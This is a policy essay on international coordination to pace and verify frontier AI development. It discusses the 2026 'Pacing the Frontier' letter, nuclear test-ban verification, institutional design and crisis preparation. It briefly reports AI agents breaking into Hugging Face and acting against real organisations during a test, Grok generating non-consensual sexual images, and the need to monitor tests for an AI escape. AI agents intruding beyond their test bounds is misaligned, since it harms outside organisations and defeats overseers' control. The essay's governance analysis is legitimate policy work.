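On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki,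 and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories were worried about AI systems doing more of the work of developing AI. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work across the whole frontier. They did not specify a sum, institution or deadline in the request.

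The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories had the regulatory climate in mind. The government had restricted Anthropic's newest models in June and then delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. It could evidently hold back American companies one at a time, but the signatories wanted tools that would work for all frontier developers, including those in other countries.

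OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI companies face the same prisoner's dilemma that discourages states from paying for safety research. A company would be more willing to slow down if its rivals promised to do the same, but only if it could check that they had kept the promise.

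The best-known American measures since then, the White House accord of September and the talks with China, have addressed related problems rather than verification itself. They could eventually support verification, but neither an auditor working for an American company nor an exchange of testing practices would show the US government what a Chinese developer was training, or show the Chinese government what an American developer was training. Governments may have recognised the need for verification most clearly in the French and Dutch versions of November's Paris Call, which the United States did not sign.

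People who want a slower pace also disagree about whether to slow down or build verification first. Nicolas Miailhe, who organises meetings between governments and AI companies, argues in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that developers should slow down first and use the time to build verification and other safeguards. The history of the nuclear test ban supports starting on verification before anyone agrees to limits, since the seismologists did their work while the superpowers went on testing. But their first large trial took eight years to reach, and a treaty took twenty. If AI verification research takes nearly as long, the tools will arrive too late for the systems that the signatories fear.

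### Where the precedent fails

Seismic waves from a nuclear test reach sensors in other countries even if the state conducting the test refuses to cooperate. In 1968 the United States and Norway agreed to build a large group of sensors in Norway, partly because the geology there was good for recording Soviet tests. They did not need Moscow's permission, though cooperation later improved the data.

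Computation mostly leaves no such signal. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate how much electricity it uses. Belfield projects that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. But electricity use does not show whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. The most useful evidence is inside the building, so an AI agreement would require intrusive access that the seismologists never needed for their trials.

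The seismologists could also test their network on thousands of earthquakes, without anyone setting off a bomb. AI has no natural equivalent, so researchers would have to stage their own violations, with one team trying to hide a training run while another looked for it.

A limit on training calculations can also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a limit that covers dangerous models one year may miss them the next. Limits on nuclear explosions don't have this problem, because a one-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1976.

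In other respects, AI should be easier to monitor. Miailhe estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, so an agreement between the two could cover about 90% of it, whereas the seismologists needed stations on every continent. Inspectors could also use chip manufacturers' sales records to decide where to start looking, and the seismologists had no equivalent source.

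A first AI trial could still copy much of the 1984 design. Each country would choose one data centre and train a harmless model of an agreed size there. The country would routinely report the number of chips, their hours of use and the electricity consumed, and release more detailed records only on request. Some teams would secretly try to exceed the agreed size. Governments would have to provide a mandate, computing time and staff, but would not have to open a frontier laboratory or accept any limit on their real models. If a team cheated successfully, the others would learn which method had failed before a treaty depended on it.

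## What the cases have in common, and what concerted action would require

Governments have supported every kind of international work on AI safety to some extent, but none of it does well on all five tests. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | Mandate | Money | Access | Membership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' declarations** | Not binding | None attached | Left to companies | Changes with each text | Led to the Report and the Network |
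| **The Report** | One edition at a time | Under £1 million in contracts | Published work only | 29 countries, with China but without the US | Circulated to officials |
| **The UN Panel** | Until February 2029 | Four voluntary donors | Published work only | Experts from 37 countries, despite US opposition | Discussed by governments in Geneva |
| **The Network** | A mission statement | Each member's own budget | No joint tests of unreleased models | Ten members, with the US but without China | Better joint tests and written guidance |
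| **AISI's early testing** | No legal power | Largest known institute budget | Deep, but interrupted in 2026 | Britain, with American consent | Anthropic redesigned some safeguards |
| **US–China talks** | An agreement between two leaders | None announced | None to each other's models | Both great powers | No sign yet of a working incident channel |
| **Shared research funding** | Separate grants | £27 million, plus up to C$300 million for LawZero | Depends on companies | Several middle powers, without the US or China | Too early to judge |
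| **Research on verifying AI agreements** | No common mandate | No joint fund | No shared test site | Separate research teams | No international trial |

The efforts with the most members tend to have the least access. The UN Panel has a firm mandate but sees only what others publish. AISI has examined models with their filters switched off, but only because a few companies and one foreign government allowed it. A better charter would not change this, because developers will show a few trusted testers things they would not show 193 states.

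Scientists' findings have changed decisions mainly where the scientists had access. The clearest example is that Anthropic redesigned safeguards after AISI and its American counterpart found ways around them. The Report and the UN Panel reach far more governments, but there is no public evidence that either has led to a new law or delayed a release.

The United States has been more willing to take part when the group is small or the work is technical. It remains in the Network and is talking to China, but it withdrew its backing from the Report and voted against the UN Panel. Its endorsement of the New Delhi declaration fits this pattern less well, though the declaration committed it to very little. The eight cases in the table cannot prove any of this, but they suggest where a new effort would run into trouble.

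### Mandates that continue by default

Britain decides on the Report one edition at a time, and the Alignment Project had no second round in 2026 for researchers who missed the first. This makes it very hard for scientists to plan long experiments. By contrast, the seismologists who prepared for the nuclear test ban worked under one mandate for more than a decade.

A new scientific body should have a mandate of at least five years that continues unless its members vote to end it. Five years would include at least one election in most democracies. A government that had lost interest would then have to act publicly to stop the work, whereas today it can let the work lapse.

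Setting up such a body need not take long. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD recalls that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and set up a task force against money laundering in 1989. The former official would decide an AI body's tasks first, then provide the experts and money for them.

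A standing mandate can help a body survive, but it can't stop members from leaving. As a warning, the same essay cites the minimum corporate tax of 15% that governments agreed on through the OECD in 2021. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office.

### Access on written terms

AISI depends on the consent of developers and the US government, and either can withdraw it without giving a reason. Written terms should specify which version of a model the testers receive, how long American agencies may examine it first, what security the testers must maintain, and who will see the results. A secure site would help the testers meet the security terms. British officials need those security terms as much as American officials do, because agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real organisations.

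Chinese models would be more difficult. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues judge in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026) that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. A sealed test would in principle avoid giving outsiders this access, but rival governments do not yet trust the same hardware. Britain and the United States could agree on terms much sooner, and other allies could then ask for the same terms.

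### Money that survives a departure

The sums governments have pooled are small even compared with what companies spend on lobbying them. Chatham House cites a figure of $175 million for the digital industry's lobbying in Brussels in 2025, about five times the Alignment Project's total funding.

How members share the costs matters as well as the total. If a member that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others must increase their contributions by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep the work going. With four equal donors, one departure raises the others' contributions by a third. With 21, the increase is only 5%. Rich countries would probably pay more than an equal share, so the founders should cap each member's share. A cap of 15% would keep the increase below 18%.

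Twenty countries and the EU called for controls on frontier models in autumn 2026. If they split the $309 million yearly cost of a safety laboratory equally, each would pay less than $15 million a year, about what the United States spends on CAISI. They should commit the money for the full length of the mandate and give two years' notice before leaving, so that researchers have time to finish a project or find another funder.

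### A design that works without Washington and Beijing

Other governments can do a good deal without either great power. They can test open-weight models, improve testing methods, and rehearse what to do after an incident. They cannot examine an unreleased American model unless the US government agrees, so they should not make the whole programme depend on that access.

It should still be easy for the great powers to join. A newcomer could begin as an observer, contribute test results instead of money, and take part in one project without endorsing the others. It should not have to sign earlier political declarations. The Network already allows some of this flexibility, since the United States skipped the July 2025 exercise without leaving, but China has no similar way to take part.

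Members would also need to offer something that outsiders want. Ho and colleagues suggested cheap licences for a joint project's commercial inventions. These might tempt smaller countries, but probably not the United States, whose companies already lead the field.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," according to IPS Journal. He presumably meant this as a warning against regulating early, but it is also a good argument for funding research.

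### Topics chosen by risk

Governments often keep information about AI secret for good reasons, so the members should sort topics by what working on each together would reveal. Incident forms and experiments on open-weight models could be open to everyone, while tests of whether a model can help with weapons should stay with small groups of cleared staff.

Companies could share more without giving up their secrets. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues want them to exchange methods for explaining models' behaviour where this has no implications for national security or competition. Where competition is an obstacle, they suggest anonymous or combined reports, which would hide each company's details but show whether several had the same problem.

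Members may choose only the safest topics and spend years agreeing on vocabulary. To prevent this, they should write down, for each proposal, the most damaging thing a rival could learn from it and the decision its result would inform. They could drop any proposal that would inform no decision, even if it was safe.

### Somebody who has to answer

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to work out shared thresholds for unacceptable risk, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. Two and a half years later, the signatories of the Paris Call were still promising to build a common framework for managing risk. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) covers a letter in which more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. That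 deadline is a few weeks away, and governments have not reached that agreement.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a similar complaint about the Paris Call. He told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but it would never work without regulators and others to follow it up.

Each scientific body therefore needs a named recipient for its findings. In Britain, this could be the technology secretary, who would have 60 days to say in writing whether the government accepted a finding and what it would do about it. The government could reject the finding but would have to explain why. At the UN, the two ambassadors who chair the Global Dialogue could collect voluntary replies from states.

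The OECD's convention against bribery offers a tougher model. According to IPS Journal, its technical body prepares an assessment of each country, which the members approve by "consensus minus one". A single objection should therefore not be enough to block an assessment. An AI body could use the same rule for reports on how well a government's institute or developers had followed agreed methods.

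*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes how governments can act when the evidence is too uncertain to give reliable probabilities. They can reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far a failure spreads, and keep their policies easy to change. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer from an AI attack, whether the chance of one is 1% or 20%.

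### Chatham House's case for preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding rules for frontier AI under present conditions, however well they design their summits. They blame the incentives of those involved:

- The United States can regulate its leading companies at home if it wants to, so it has little reason to accept limits from abroad. It and China both hope that winning the race will bring a decisive strategic advantage.
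- Middle powers worry about losing access to frontier technology and have less appetite for strict rules as a result.
- Companies hold most of the information, expertise and computing power, and competition rewards them for speed and secrecy.
- Trust in governments, the media and scientific institutions has declined in many democracies, which makes it harder to agree on the facts.

These barriers reinforce one another. A regulator without access to models cannot establish how dangerous they are, and without that evidence it struggles to win support for demanding access.

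The paper suggests that a crisis could break the deadlock, and compares three earlier ones. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then replaced an existing forum with the Financial Stability Board and tightened the rules on how much capital banks must hold.

The WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. Covid-19 was a far larger disaster, with over 7 million recorded deaths, but governments disputed its origins, competed for vaccines, and built few lasting arrangements for the next emergency.

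Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules when the harm is undeniable and all major powers suffer from it. Lasting rules are also more likely if experts in the field already have authority and existing institutions can coordinate the response.

They advise governments to prepare now by drafting agreements they can adopt quickly, with a fixed core and optional parts for different kinds of crisis. They also want governments to give their AI institutes formal duties in an emergency, set up direct lines between officials, and practise with invented scenarios. They suggest that the Network could host teams of experts ready to help any member, and consider this a better starting point than a "CERN for AI". They admit that the approach is second-best, since it would be better to agree before anyone is hurt.

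Wilkinson and colleagues' best example of preparation, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, also weakens the claim that progress needs a crisis. The amendment phases down HFCs, a group of chemicals used mainly in cooling. Officials had a full draft ready years before enough governments were willing to adopt it, so they could move fast when the politics changed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute that change to political alignment and mention no disaster that caused it. They also cite climate change as a crisis to which governments have responded inadequately, and three case studies cannot show how often crises lead to good rules.

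### What the events of 2026 suggest

The break-in at Hugging Face in July meets about half of the paper's conditions. Investigators documented what had happened, and the break-in fell within cybersecurity, where experts already have authority. But the known damage was limited to a few organisations, and the major powers did not suffer equally. The Network had no formal role in an emergency.

Wilkinson and colleagues' reasoning suggested that the likely result would resemble the aftermath of WannaCry, with some changes within countries and few between them. That is roughly what happened. Six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and Britain began considering how to use legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House. Internationally, there were new declarations and an incident channel, but there is no public sign that the channel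 is working.

The events are therefore consistent with the argument, but they test it only weakly. A binding agreement in the autumn would have shown the power of a crisis, and the absence of an agreement can be explained by the crisis having been too small. The argument would be seriously weakened if a disaster struck all the major powers when institutions were ready to respond, and still led to no agreement.

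Governments created the Network and the UN Panel before the summer's incidents, and Macron was already calling for joint regulation in June. None of these exceptions is binding, so they do not contradict what the paper says about binding rules. They do suggest that scientific cooperation can advance without a crisis, even when regulation cannot.

A crisis can also drive governments apart. The White House's request over British access followed a summer of break-ins, and security was among the reported reasons. After a much worse incident, the US government might bar all foreigners from examining such models, as states kept vaccines for themselves during the pandemic. Scientists would then lose access when they most needed it, which is a strong reason to settle the terms of access beforehand.

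### The case for small technical steps

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow fields, and say that voluntary exchanges have helped experts reach consensus despite national differences, for example on red lines. Others would build much more on such cooperation.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) starts from an incident that almost everyone agreed was harmful. In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and the French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X. But no government could act for the others, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal.

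The essay proposes that national AI institutes, including China's, form a standing rapid-response network and commit to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements with a minimum duty to respond that every signatory could meet under its existing laws. This plan does not need a treaty or a new institution. According to the essay, such agreements could take effect within months and later support an international agency.

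Past efforts offer some support for this approach. The seismologists started with short reports on earthquakes and eventually developed a monitoring system that treaty negotiators could adopt. The national institutes have learned from each joint test how to run the next one better.

But three years of such cooperation have not given scientists a right to see any model. Good relations between AISI and its American counterpart did not prevent the White House's request. Trust between experts seems to help once officials have decided to cooperate, but it has not yet changed the minds of officials who have decided against cooperating.

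The two camps recommend much of the same work, including hotlines, faster exchange of information and a larger role for the national institutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Both camps could use such scenarios, and writing them would take few resources.

They differ on what technical work can achieve by itself. The record so far supports Chatham House's view, because methods have improved while legal authority has hardly changed. The sensible course is to continue the technical work but write it in a form that governments could put into force quickly. For example, a test procedure with a blank for the responsible ministry's name is more useful in an emergency than one that only a specialist can interpret.

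### Three routes

Governments could organise a larger effort through the UN, through a coalition of middle powers, or around an agreement between the United States and China.

| | Universal UN body | Coalition of middle powers | US–China core |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Slow | Fast for research, slower for common rules | Fast while both leaders want it |
| **Legitimacy** | Highest | Moderate, and higher with poorer members | Low outside the two countries |
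| **Access to frontier models** | None at present | Some leverage through markets | Potentially the greatest, but nothing shared so far |
| **Resistance to a change of government** | Strong mandate, but voluntary money | Good if no member pays too much | Weak |

The UN's great advantage is that no country can complain of being left out. But the UN took nearly three years to get from Guterres's creation of an advisory body to the Panel's first report. A UN body with powers over companies would take longer still, because states would have to negotiate those powers. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that seeking consensus at the UN can reduce a text to the little that everyone will accept. The UN is not always inclusive, either. A writer in IPS Journal complains that, apart from states' representatives, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke at the Security Council's meeting on AI.

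A coalition of middle powers could begin sooner. Norway and Finland led the call by 20 countries and the EU for common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency. The signatories include Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as well as Canada and Australia, so the group extends beyond Western democracies. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, recommends coalitions of this kind and quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, on building them issue by issue. Canada and Norway have agreed to explore joint work on safe frontier models, according to a Norwegian government statement.

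The coalition's main problem is access. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that middle powers admit companies to their combined markets only if they accept testing before deployment and independent audits. A developer would presumably agree if it expected its earnings in those markets to outweigh the expense of the tests and any trouble with its own government. Each new member would increase the potential earnings, and so the pressure on developers to agree.

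But the calculation fails if Washington forbids the company to comply. It also does not apply to a model the company never sells abroad, such as Claude Mythos 5.1. The members would also hurt themselves by shutting out the best models, and companies know this.

At the G7 meeting in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different coalition, a US-led alliance that would set rules for AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Canada was in favour, but the lunch at which they presented the idea had no binding outcome. Such an alliance could solve the access problem while the United States supported it, but that support could weaken suddenly, as the events of September 2026 show.

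The United States and China could do the most if they agreed, since together they have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. In May they promised to talk, and in September they agreed on an incident channel. But the arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi, and Trump has two years left in office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that he expected no trouble between them while both remained in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

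The two countries also agreed in September to accelerate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and this part of the agreement might last longer. If officers on both sides could use those channels to report AI incidents too, the connection might remain even if the trade talks collapsed.

A coalition of middle powers should go first, because it can start without waiting for unwilling governments. It would need Britain, which has the best-funded institute but did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish statement. The UN Panel could give poorer countries a say in what the coalition studies. The United States and China should keep their channel separate for now, since neither would want other governments listening when it reported an accident. The coalition, the UN Panel and the US-China channel could still use the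 same incident form.

### First steps, and how failure would show

Work that needs nobody else's permission comes first. The dates are ambitious, but most of them coincide with meetings that governments have already planned.

| Step | Who would have to act | By when | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree on an incident form and rehearse its use** | The Network, with Chinese experts invited | April 2027 | Institutes classify the same invented incident differently and leave the form as it is |
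| **Give the Paris Call's repository a host and a budget** | The Call's signatories | UN Dialogue in New York, May 2027 | It contains company summaries but no results that outsiders can check |
| **Open a fund for at least five years** | Middle powers, including Britain | AI summit in Geneva, June 2027 | The pledges reuse old money or need renewal every year |
| **Sign terms for early access** | Britain, the United States and developers | September 2027 | A developer misses a deadline and nobody has to explain why |
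| **Adopt a duty to respond and a crisis agreement** | Willing G20 members | G20 summit in Manchester, November 2027 | Leaders "welcome" scientific findings but name nobody to answer them |
| **Hold the first verification trial** | Several countries with large data centres | End of 2028 | The organisers claim success without letting a team try to cheat |

The later steps would build on the early ones. Officials cannot write a crisis agreement until they have defined what counts as an incident, and the rehearsals would show whether their definition works. A verification trial needs money and computing time, which the fund could provide. Britain and the United States could also use the repository's standard format to specify what testers should report.

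Early access is the only step that cannot succeed without the United States. If talks on it fail, the other members should carry on with open-weight models and accept that their warnings will come later. They should not delay the fund in the hope that the United States will sign. Burnham will also have to decide what to do if the United States objects to the crisis agreement at the G20. Willing members could sign it separately and leave it open to the rest, but he would then have to give up on a single global set of principles.

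The July break-in shows that a crisis agreement would have to cover monitoring as well as notification. Suppose an agreement had required a developer's government to notify the other members within 48 hours whenever an AI system entered the computers of an organisation outside a test. OpenAI revealed its agents' role about a week after the attack, so it would have missed a deadline that ran from the attack. If the 48 hours ran from when the company found out, it could have complied, but the warning would still have come late. The agreement would therefore also need to require developers to monitor their tests closely enough to notice an escape while it was happening, and scientists would have to work out how to do this.
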